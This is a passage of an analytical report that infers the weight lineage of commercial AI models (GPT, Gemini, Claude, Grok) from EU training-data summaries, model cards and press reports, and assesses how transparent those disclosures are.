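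Developers also complain about the work involved. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reply that small research teams and open-source developers have published good summaries, so well-funded companies should be able to as well. This answers the complaint about effort but not the one about secrecy, since open developers have already chosen to disclose most of their secrets. The dependencies line, however, takes little effort to fill in, because a company knows which checkpoint it started training from.

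## OpenAI: what its filings say about GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI keeps the weights of its commercial models private, so outsiders can't run the kind of test that linked Miqu to Llama 2. The best public evidence about their ancestry is in the training-data summaries OpenAI publishes for the EU. In three of these, for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". DeepSeek and Meta entered only "N/A" on the same line.

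OpenAI probably pretrained a new base for each of the three and built most of the flagship releases in between on one of those bases, though it hasn't said so explicitly. The table gives the most likely lineage, but most of it is inference.

| Release | Likeliest starting weights | Support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Random values | Reported by outside analysts |
| o1 (December 2024) and o3 (April 2025) | GPT-4o's base or a close relative | Inferred from the same report |
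| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Random values | Inferred from an OpenAI engineer's account |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | The same start as GPT-4o | Inferred from an experiment |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Not GPT-4.5's base, possibly GPT-4o's | Inferred from compute estimates |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Random values | Inferred from OpenAI's filing, with a conflicting press report |
| GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 (early 2026) | GPT-5.2's base | Inferred from missing filings |
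| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Random values | Inferred from OpenAI's filing and a press report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (summer 2026) | GPT-5.5's base | Inferred from a missing filing |
| GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | Random values, in runs of their own | Inferred from separate filings |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Random values | Inferred from OpenAI's filing |

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

The best-known claim about this period comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres. In *TPUv7*, an article about Google's chips, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run "that was broadly deployed for a new frontier model" since GPT-4o. They made the claim to show how hard it was to do what Google had just done with Gemini 3. It may well be true, but it comes from outside OpenAI, and there are no public weights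 to test it on.

The SemiAnalysis claim holds only if GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI had finished a very large training run, was too expensive to count as broadly deployed. Customers paid 15 times as much per input token as they did for GPT-4o and 10 times as much per output token, and Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, thinks the model never justified its running costs. Lockwood also quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the same stack (its training software and hardware) as GPT-4.

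If SemiAnalysis's claim is right, OpenAI did not pretrain a new full-scale base for o1, o3, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason, which requires an existing model to start from, and GPT-4o's base is the obvious candidate. In a separate experiment, hidden traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which suggests that they share starting weights, because such transfer usually fails between models that don't. But "full-scale" is loose enough that OpenAI could have pretrained a medium-sized base for any of these models without contradicting SemiAnalysis.

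Old knowledge cutoffs, which brokencode and super256 discussed in a forum thread that quotes the SemiAnalysis sentence, don't settle the question either.

*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives two reasons for the estimated drop. OpenAI chose to expand post-training because it gave better returns at the time, and the company could not quickly scale it up to match GPT-4.5's compute. Doing so on a model with as much pretraining as GPT-4.5 would have run into limits on time and on compute for experiments. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's whole development, including experiments, probably used more compute than GPT-4.5's, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

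This makes GPT-4.5 an unlikely parent for GPT-5. Pretraining presumably accounted for most of GPT-4.5's compute, and the total for a successor built on the same base would include all of that pretraining compute. But the estimate is consistent with GPT-5 being built on either GPT-4o's base or a new base of modest size. Epoch AI also made the estimate from outside OpenAI.

GPT-5's missing summary loosely fits the first possibility. OpenAI released the model just after the EU duty began, and AIAL has no summary for it. If GPT-5 was GPT-4o's base with new post-training, OpenAI could argue that the two were one model, on the market since 2024, and that the summary isn't due until August 2027. Or OpenAI may just not have written one. AIAL doesn't list GPT-5 among the models with missing summaries, but it may have confused GPT-5 with GPT-5.5, since AIAL's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives GPT-5.5's release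 date as 7 August 2025, which is GPT-5's.

### Three filings and the word "lifecycle"

OpenAI used the same wording about ancestry in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The rest of the three documents is also largely the same, but a few entries differ.

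| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the EU market from | 11 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Summary last updated | 30 July 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Period of web crawling | About 2018 to August 2025 | About 2018 to December 2025 | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Latest data | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| Video in the training data | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
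| Named models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5, the o-series, the GPT-4 family | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 |

The form's question covers only earlier models already on the EU market, but OpenAI's denial covers any "prior model". The denial could still be true if GPT-5.5 started from an unreleased checkpoint trained a year earlier, because OpenAI might regard that checkpoint as an early stage of GPT-5.5 and not as a prior model.

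OpenAI then states that the information about training data applies to the named model and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Under the European Commission's guidelines, if GPT-5.5 were only GPT-5.2 with more training, it would belong to GPT-5.2's lifecycle, and OpenAI would at most have had to update the old summary. Instead, OpenAI wrote new summaries for both GPT-5.5 and Astra, which implies three lifecycles, each beginning with its own large pretraining run.

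This inference could fail, since Apertus 1.5 got a new summary despite being built on Apertus 1.0. But OpenAI denied having modified an earlier model, whereas the Apertus team did not. If OpenAI had quietly continued an old flagship each time, its denial would be misleading in a way that "N/A" is not.

The data entries are consistent with new runs but don't prove them. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the amount of video moved up a band, and web crawling continued for another four months. Continued pretraining could produce both changes. For Astra, the crawling period starts about five years earlier than before, which may mean that OpenAI put its web data together afresh. (OpenAI was founded in 2015, so somebody else must have collected the oldest pages, although GPTBot is the only crawler it names.)

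OpenAI's dates are also vague. It writes that Astra's training data includes "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". Read literally, this means only that some of the data was collected by then, which would be true of almost any date. OpenAI presumably means that the newest data is from 6 August, four weeks before the launch. Data that recent was probably used in post-training rather than the main pretraining run.

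Readers also cannot easily tell what OpenAI has changed between versions of a summary. AIAL graded a version of the GPT-5.5 document dated 26 June 2026 and complained that OpenAI had not marked changes from earlier versions. The copy dated 29 July is still labelled "v1".

### Was GPT-5.5 the first new base since GPT-4.5?

GPT-5.5, codenamed "Spud", came out on 23 April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* supports the idea that it had a new base. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) quotes OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman calling it "a new class of intelligence" and "a faster, sharper thinker for fewer tokens" than GPT-5.4. OpenAI also said GPT-5.5 responds as fast as GPT-5.4. Brockman's descriptions and the speed claim are as consistent with a good round of post-training as with a new base.

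The Next Web's headline described GPT-5.5 as the first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5, which would mean that GPT-5.2 did not have a fully retrained base. This is consistent with OpenAI's filing for GPT-5.5 but not with its filing for GPT-5.2, because OpenAI says that neither model was a modification of a prior one.

The Next Web could be wrong about GPT-5.2. OpenAI may have pretrained a new base for it in late 2025 without announcing it, and a reporter in April would have had no way of knowing. That would also fit the SemiAnalysis claim, which appeared on 28 November, 13 days before GPT-5.2.

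Or the two could be using different standards. "Fully retrained" has no fixed meaning, and GPT-5.2's base might have been new but smaller than GPT-4.5's or GPT-5.5's. Or OpenAI might have made GPT-5.2 by continuing to pretrain an older unreleased checkpoint, and might regard everything from that checkpoint onward as one model.

The filing deserves more weight than the headline because OpenAI knows how it trained the model and regulators can fine it for a false summary. The timing also suggests a new base. If GPT-5.2 came from GPT-4o's base, OpenAI could have argued that no summary was due until August 2027, as with GPT-5, but it published one in 2026. GPT-5.2 probably had a new base, though of the three flagships with filings, this conclusion is least certain for GPT-5.2.

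SemiAnalysis later changed its assessment. Its *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, written after OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, says OpenAI "has overcome their pre-training issues" and is working on a much larger model codenamed "Doug". Doug may have become GPT-6 Astra, but it could equally have come later or been cancelled.

### Luna has a summary and Sol has none

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 as a series of three models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as the balanced model for everyday work and Luna as the fast and affordable one. Only Luna has a training-data summary, and AIAL still lists Sol and Terra as missing theirs. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) dates Luna's summary to 23 July, two weeks after the model's release, and classes Luna as a "New model".

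It seems backwards to document the cheapest model and not the flagship. The AI Accountability Lab suggested an innocent explanation, that Luna might be Sol's base, but this is unlikely. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* lists Luna at a fifth of Sol's price, which suggests a much smaller network, and enlarging a small network that much would be a strange way to build a flagship.

A better explanation is that Sol uses GPT-5.5's base model. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 covers all later releases in that model's lifecycle, so if Sol is GPT-5.5 with more training, OpenAI may believe the summary already covers it. Luna is a much smaller network, so it probably had its own pretraining run and would need its own summary.

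The GPT-5.4 series follows the same pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* calls nano "the smallest, cheapest version of GPT-5.4". AIAL's table lists a summary for nano but none for the full-size GPT-5.4. If the full-size model has GPT-5.2's base, the GPT-5.2 summary covers it. GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model from the same interval (February 2026), has no summary either.

A few outside signs point the same way:

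- OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 nano* gives that model a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025, and August 2025 is also the latest data date for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.4 series therefore seems to use much the same data, though nano shows that the same data can go into separate networks.
- In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the model's system card, OpenAI compares it with GPT-5.2 Thinking, since there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking.
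- Sol costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Terra costs half as much, and OpenAI describes Terra as half the price of GPT-5.5, so Sol and GPT-5.5 cost the same.

None of these signs is worth much alone.

The explanation also accounts less well for the middle-sized models. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra have no summaries, although each is presumably smaller than its flagship. OpenAI could have pruned them from the larger models, which would keep them in the same lifecycle, or trained them separately without filing summaries. OpenAI also calls Sol "a next-generation model", which suggests a new base, but the phrase, like "new class of intelligence", is too vague to confirm one.

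OpenAI may also just be late in publishing a separate summary for Sol. The available GPT-5.2 summary is dated more than seven months after that model's release and three days before enforcement began. If a separate Sol summary appears with the same denial about prior models, there will be little reason left to think Sol shares a base with GPT-5.5.

Even if Sol does share GPT-5.5's base, OpenAI hasn't made that clear to customers. The Commission wants a summary that covers several versions to name each one. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 document a month after previewing Sol, but it names only GPT-5.5 as covered. Readers who find the phrase "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle" still have to work out which releases it means. A list of product names would have shown whether the document covers Luna and Sol.

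OpenAI's system cards also leave weight inheritance unclear. The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* describe training with the same sentences about data filtering and reinforcement learning, which could apply to any of the company's reasoning models. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* lists the GPT-5.6 series' parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

A product name doesn't identify one fixed set of weights either. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes new versions of Sol and Luna that kept the old names, so a researcher who tested Sol in July and a customer who bought it in September may have used different models. European customers can request model documentation through a form linked from OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page, but OpenAI might not name the base checkpoint in its reply.

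### The text that links GPT-4 to Astra

GPT-6 Astra probably has none of GPT-5.5's weights, but OpenAI acknowledges that it trained Astra on text written by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. That statement is much firmer than anything known about OpenAI's weights. Readers can use the same section of the earlier filings to trace model-written training text back through earlier models.

GPT-4 family models, o-series models and GPT-5 wrote some of GPT-5.2's training data. GPT-5.4, which probably inherited GPT-5.2's weights, wrote some of the training data for GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 then wrote some of Astra's. If GPT-5.4 did inherit those weights, a habit could have passed from the GPT-4 family to Astra, partly through text and partly through weights, even though Astra's own weights started at random. The habit would have had to survive several rounds of training and filtering, and most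 probably wouldn't.

The lists are incomplete. OpenAI introduces each with "including", so other models on the market may have contributed. "GPT-5.6" could mean Sol, Terra, Luna or all three, in their July or August versions. OpenAI says it also used specialised internal models and third-party models, but doesn't name them. It says these may write examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding, multimodal understanding, safety and evaluation. These parts of training most directly shape how an assistant behaves, so an auditor would particularly want to know which models wrote the examples. The filings also omit the amount of synthetic text, so the lists don't distinguish a model that wrote a thousand examples from one that wrote a billion.

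Text from older models can also enter a new model's training data through customers' conversations. In all three filings, OpenAI ticks "No" when asked whether it trained on users' interactions with the model and "Yes" when asked about interactions with its other products, which it identifies as ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. The distinction is small, because people use ChatGPT and Codex to talk to OpenAI's models, and those conversations contain earlier models' answers as well as users' questions. If OpenAI trains on both sides of a conversation, the training data includes text from every model its customers were using at the time, whether or not OpenAI lists that model under synthetic data.

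### GPT-6.1 Astra and whatever comes next

The Astra summary would also cover a GPT-6 Sol or a GPT-6.1 model if OpenAI built it on Astra's base. The shared GPT-6 name is some evidence of a shared base but not proof, since GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 probably have different bases despite their similar names. If OpenAI instead gave a later GPT-6 model its own pretraining run, customers would learn of it from a new summary, provided OpenAI published one on time.

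OpenAI has shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could still post-train the same base again, or continue training the finished model, and sell the result under another name. If GPT-6.1 Astra shares GPT-6 Astra's base, the new product would belong to a lifecycle that already has a summary. If GPT-6.1 Astra has its own base, the product would need a new summary, but OpenAI wouldn't have to name GPT-6.1 Astra on the dependencies line, because that model never reached the EU market. In either case, OpenAI could fill in the form correctly without telling customers that their model came from one it had decided not to release.

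## Google: the Gemini 3 Pro family

Google keeps the weights of its Gemini models private, but it tells customers more than OpenAI does about which earlier models they were built from. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", the same words OpenAI later used in its EU filings. For at least 11 later models, Google has named an earlier Gemini model that the new one "is based on". For example, Google has disclosed that Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro, while OpenAI has not disclosed which base it used for GPT-5.6 Sol.

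Google doesn't define "based on", though. The phrase could mean that a new model inherited the old one's weights, or only that it learned from the old one's outputs. The model cards don't make clear which meaning applies to the cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite models, which are probably smaller networks than Pro.

### The family tree

Google has filed a single EU summary for "the Gemini 3 Pro family of models", titled *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) and dated 2 July. In it, Google repeats its statement about 3 Pro and adds that each later member of the family is based on 3 Pro. It names seven: Gemini 3 Pro Image, 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro, 3.1 Flash Image, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Flash Live and 3.5 Flash. Google introduces the list with "such as", so it may not be complete, and refers readers to the model cards for details.

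Google gives a fuller family tree in those cards. In the table, the parents are Google's own statements and the last column is inference.

| Model | Parent named by Google | Likeliest relationship |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Pro (November 2025) | None | New pretraining run |
| 3 Pro Image (November 2025) | 3 Pro | Parent's weights, trained further to produce images |
| 3 Flash (December 2025) | 3 Pro | Unsettled: pruned or distilled |
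| 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 3 Pro | Parent's weights, trained further |
| 3.1 Flash Image (February 2026) | 3 Flash | Parent's weights, trained further to produce images |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite (March 2026) | 3 Pro | Unsettled: pruned or distilled |
| 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 3 Flash | Parent's weights, but less certain |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) | 3.1 Flash-Lite | Parent's weights, but less certain |
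| 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | 3.5 Flash | Parent's weights, with newer data |
| Robotics-ER 2 (July 2026) | 3.5 Flash | Parent's weights, fine-tuned for robotics |
| 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 3.6 Flash | Parent's weights, trained further |
| 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | 3.7 Flash | Parent's weights, trained further |

Google's statement about Gemini 3 Pro most likely means that the company trained the model from scratch. As with OpenAI's statement, the wording doesn't fully rule out that Google started from an unreleased checkpoint it doesn't regard as a "prior model".

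The EU summary leaves out some of the steps in between. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) both name 3 Flash as the parent. Both models are still based on 3 Pro indirectly, so the summary isn't wrong. But readers need the cards to see that any fault Google introduced while training 3 Flash could have passed through the weights to 3.5 Flash but not to 3.1 Pro. The model in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) is five steps from 3 Pro, and the one in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) is on a separate branch.

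### What "based on" could mean

The simplest possibility is that Google loaded the older model's weights and kept training. This seems the most natural explanation for 3.1 Pro, which replaced 3 Pro in the same role three months later. It also fits specialised models, such as the image model described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model for spatial and physical reasoning that Google DeepMind (2026) says is based on 3.5 Flash.

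A smaller network can't hold all of its parent's weights. Google could have made 3 Flash by pruning 3 Pro, perhaps by removing some of its experts. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. Or Google could have distilled 3 Pro into a new network, which would have inherited none of 3 Pro's weights. At its loosest, "based on" might mean only that the two models share a design and training data.

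Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes the model as "built off of the Gemini 3 Pro reasoning foundation." This phrase might refer to a base model or to the data and methods Google used to teach 3 Pro to reason. For the architecture, Google refers readers to the 3 Pro card, which describes a sparse mixture-of-experts network but doesn't give its size.

Prices suggest that Flash-Lite, at least, is much smaller than Pro. Google charges $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google DeepMind, 2026), an eighth of its prices for 3.1 Pro. Price is weak evidence of size, though, as Cursor's pricing of Composer 2.5 showed.

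The cards' hardware descriptions provide another small clue. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the 3 Pro card for architecture, training data, hardware and software. The cards for 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite also refer readers to the 3 Pro card for architecture and data, but they state separately that Google trained each model on its own TPU chips. The cards for 3.5 Flash and its successors again cite the parent's card for hardware too. So Google describes the hardware separately for the two models where the network probably changed size. If this is deliberate, 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite each had a substantial training run of their own, which would fit either pruning or distillation.

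It may well be unintentional, because Google copies text from one card to the next. In the 3 Flash card, for example, the sentence about training data calls the model "Gemini 3 Pro Image".

Google's use of the phrase elsewhere is a better reason not to assume shared weights. In its EU summary for Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models, Google writes that each later member "is based on Gemma 4". The members include E2B, E4B, 12B and 26B A4B, whose names indicate different sizes, and none is called simply Gemma 4. The phrase therefore can't mean that they all started from the same full set of weights. The smaller models also aren't just cut-down copies of the largest one, since E2B, E4B and 12B accept audio and the 31B model does not, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*.

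Because Google publishes Gemma's weights, outsiders could use Zhu and colleagues' second test, which can match layers of different widths, to compare Gemma models of different sizes. Finding shared weights would show that Google had pruned or otherwise reused weights within one family described as "based on" a common model. That would be more informative than anything in the Gemini model cards, though it wouldn't prove that Google made Gemini 3 Flash the same way.

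### A knowledge cutoff with two dates

The later Flash models offer better evidence of inherited weights. In the EU summary, Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for 3 Pro and says it "may periodically update models after this date". It gives no separate dates for the other members of the family. Developers are supposed to report the latest date on which they collected training data, which for 3 Pro is probably after January 2025. Google released the model ten months after the cutoff and presumably gathered some of its post-training data in between.

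Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) then moved the cutoff to March 2026 but didn't describe the new data. For training data, it refers readers to the card for 3.5 Flash, which refers them to the card for 3 Flash, which refers them to the card for 3 Pro. The data described there stops 14 months before the new cutoff.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) states that the March 2026 knowledge cutoff applies only to some subjects. In others, the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, "in line with the Gemini 3 Model Family". Google repeats this warning for 3.8 Flash.

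An old base with newer text added on some subjects would have this kind of uneven knowledge. A model trained from scratch on a 2026 copy of the web probably would not. Google could have got a similar result by reusing its old pretraining data for a new run, or by distilling from an older teacher, but the release dates make new runs less likely. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates the cards for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to 21 July, 13 August and 2 September. Google would have needed overlapping pretraining runs to give each one a new base, so these three models very probably inherited weights from one another or from a common checkpoint. It is less certain that 3.5 Flash inherited weights from 3 Flash, because the five months between them were long enough for a new run.

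Even closely related models can behave differently. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Google reports scores of 37% for 3.5 Flash, 49% for 3.6 Flash and 65% for 3.7 Flash. On Google's automated multilingual safety test, 3.6 Flash scored about 5 percentage points better than its parent, while 3.8 Flash scored about 5 points worse than its own.

### Gemini models as a source of training data

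On the EU form, Google names "the externally available Gemini 3 family of models" as the models on the market that generated synthetic training data. This can't fully explain the synthetic data in 3 Pro's original training, because Google had already listed AI-generated data among 3 Pro's training material in November 2025, and no earlier Gemini 3 model was available externally.

Google may have written the answer with later members of the family in mind. It also says that it "may use" fine-tuned versions of internal models, so an unreleased version of 3 Pro could have generated some of the original examples. Gemini 2.5 could also have generated them, and Google left this out. Customers therefore can't tell whether 3 Pro was trained on text from Gemini 2.5, even if it inherited none of that model's weights.

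An odd habit shared by 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash need not come from 3 Pro's weights, since the later models could have picked it up in many other ways. 3.5 Flash came out after 3.1 Pro and could have trained on its answers, although 3.1 Pro isn't one of its ancestors in Google's tree. The habit could also come from users' chats with the Gemini apps, which Google trains on, as OpenAI does with its users' chats.

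### Should one summary cover them all?

The AI Accountability Lab evidently doesn't accept the family-wide summary for every model. Its list of missing summaries includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google names as a member of the family. The list also includes 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, which came out after the summary's date.

The objection to sharing one document is that Google may have trained these models differently. If Flash-Lite is a new network trained by distillation, it had its own pretraining run, possibly with a different mix of data. A publisher who wanted to know whether Google had used its articles to train Flash-Lite would then learn little from a description of 3 Pro. The objection is even stronger for 3.6 and 3.7 Flash, since Google acknowledges that their knowledge extends past January 2025.

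But AIAL doesn't apply this standard consistently. Its preliminary list omits 3 Flash, which raises the same question as Flash-Lite, and 3.8 Flash, which raises the same question as 3.7.

Google doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the lab, but under the European Commission's rules it could argue that the seven models it lists meet the conditions for sharing a summary. For newer releases, it could cite the rules' six-month deadline for updating a summary after further training. Counted from 2 July, that deadline would fall in January 2027, unless 14 months of newer data is a significant change that calls for an earlier update.

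The six-month deadline applies only if the later models are the same model with more training. A new network distilled from 3 Pro would have its own lifecycle and would normally need its own summary. Whether Google must give the EU more documents could therefore depend on what Google means by "based on".

More documents might not tell the public much if Google wrote them like this one. AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026) notes that the Gemma summary "differs only minimally" from the one for the Gemini 3 Pro family. Where the form requires a list of large public datasets, Google writes in both summaries that its datasets cover sectors such as education, government, law and research. AIAL scored that part of the Gemma summary at 7% for transparency and zero for usefulness. Because Google describes two separate families in almost the same words, matching descriptions are poor evidence that it trained all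 the members of one family on the same data.

### Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 4

Google was less clear about Gemini 2.5's ancestry. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) calls 2.5 Pro "the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series". Google later used similar words for 3.1 Pro, which probably has its parent's weights, but also for 3 Flash, which may have none of its parent's weights. *Gemini 2.5 Flash* credits part of the 2.5 models' improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro to changes in architecture, but that doesn't show whether they started from Gemini 2.0's weights.

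The 2.5 Pro card dates from May 2025, two months before the Commission published a form with a "Model dependencies" line. The form probably explains why Google uses that heading in its Gemini 3 cards. But Google was already documenting models by family, and in the 2.5 Pro card it promised one detailed technical report per family. When Fortune asked about the thin safety documentation for 2.5 Pro, Google said a fuller report would follow once the family was generally available.

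Gemini 4 Argon probably has a new base, although the available evidence is secondhand. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*, an analyst's note on Alphabet's results, says Gemini 4 was still in pretraining at the time, but that run could have started from old weights. Google's index includes a separate card for Argon, and an explicit dependencies statement from Google would be better evidence than the note. If Google denies that Argon is based on an earlier model, as it did for 3 Pro, Argon would start a new family and need a new EU summary. AIAL doesn't yet list Argon's summary as either found or missing.

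## Anthropic and xAI: short answers about Claude and Grok

Google names a parent for most of its recent Gemini models. Anthropic answered "Not applicable" for Claude Opus 5 on the EU form that asks about earlier models. It is more open about models it sells side by side. It states that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but customers can't tell from this where those weights came from. xAI, the maker of Grok, gave its best-known account of a model's origins in a livestream.

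| Release | Likeliest starting weights | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | Possibly one shared base | Inferred from a shared training cutoff |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Undisclosed, but the two have identical weights | Identity stated by Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Unsettled | Anthropic's filing allows several readings |
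| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Grok 3's base | Inferred from xAI's launch presentation |
| Grok 4.5 (2026) | xAI's V9 foundation model | Reported by the press |
| Grok 4.8 (unreleased as of 10 November 2026) | Probably a new pretraining run | Inferred from a post by Elon Musk |

### What "Not applicable" could mean

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) is dated 23 July, the day the model went on the EU market. The form's question covers only models already on that market, so Anthropic's answer is compatible with at least three histories of the model.

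Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 from scratch or continued training an older base model. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and web crawling from March 2024 to July 2026. Either approach could account for these data, because developers have to include data from every stage of training.

Or Anthropic may have started from a checkpoint it has never released, possibly the one behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came out six weeks before Opus 5. Anthropic wouldn't have to name a checkpoint that was never on the market.

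Opus 5 could also be an earlier Opus model with more training. If Anthropic regards the two as one model under the EU's lifecycle rule, it would have no earlier model to name. This explanation fits the documents least well, because Anthropic could then have updated the older model's summary. Instead, it wrote a full new one, labelled "Version #1", that doesn't mention an earlier document. That isn't conclusive, as Apertus 1.5 showed.

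Anthropic may not have chosen the words this carefully, because it enters "Not applicable" seven times in the document, including for audio, an authorised representative and a list of publicly known private datasets.

Anthropic could narrow this down with one more sentence. If it adopted OpenAI's wording, that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", it would rule out the third history and make the second less likely. If it said that Opus 5 started from existing weights, it would rule out the first, and readers would then need to know whether any product already on sale had used the same weights. Naming a parent for another Claude model would also help, just as Google's denial for Gemini 3 Pro is more informative because Google names parents for later models.

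The date of the newest data doesn't help establish whether the model inherited weights. Anthropic writes that it collected some of the data "up to July 2026", the month of the launch, so it probably used the newest data for post-training. The AI Accountability Lab has criticised this kind of wording as unclear.

AIAL's own classification doesn't either. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) labels the model a "New model", but its *Claude Opus 4.5* uses the same label, and AIAL found no summary for Opus 4.5.

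### Unnamed models that wrote Claude's training text

Anthropic discloses that some of Opus 5's synthetic data came from "Anthropic models not available on the market". Opus 5 was therefore trained on text from at least one unreleased model, whether or not it also inherited weights from one.

The form also asks for the names of any models on the market that generated training data. Anthropic gives only types of model (speech-to-text, large language and vision-language), so readers can't tell whether these include earlier Claude models or another company's. OpenAI's list for GPT-6 Astra is incomplete, but it names three generations of GPT.

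Opus 5 may also have learned from earlier models through conversations. Anthropic trains on chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and says it may use data from its employees' work with "internal-only model versions". Like OpenAI's user data, these data may include older models' answers, some from models that customers could never use.

### A summary for nearly every recent release

AIAL lists nine summaries from Anthropic, covering Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview, Fable 5 with Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It has graded all of them except the one for Opus 5.5. All eight graded summaries got a D+ for usefulness. For transparency, Haiku 5.5 got a C+ and the other seven got a C. AIAL found no summary for six older models, including Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

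OpenAI's missing summaries were a clue to shared bases, because the company seems to let one document cover later releases. Anthropic, by contrast, filed separate summaries for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, even though the update was small, judging by the version numbers, so a separate summary doesn't imply a separate base. The AI Accountability Lab prefers separate summaries to Google's single document for a whole family because they often show important differences between models.

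All six missing summaries are for models numbered 4.1 to 4.6. Anthropic probably began writing summaries with the models it released in the months before enforcement. It might argue that the six models were continuations of one already on the market when the duty began in August 2025, which would give it until August 2027 to document them. But if it were relying on that argument, it would have had little reason to file separately for Opus 4.8.

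Among Claude models, only the Fable and Mythos pairs share a summary. That fits the EU's rule on shared summaries, because each pair is one model.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 calls them "two configurations of a new large language model" and states that Fable 5 has "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5". This is the clearest statement about weights in Anthropic's recent documents. Mythos 5 is for a small number of vetted partners, while Fable 5 is for general use. Fable 5 also has extra classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for requests about subjects such as hacking and biology.

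When the cybersecurity classifiers detect such a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. An outsider comparing the three models' answers to hacking questions would match Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 and miss that it is the same model as Mythos 5. Anyone studying a product through its outputs needs to know which model wrote each answer before drawing conclusions about the product's weights.

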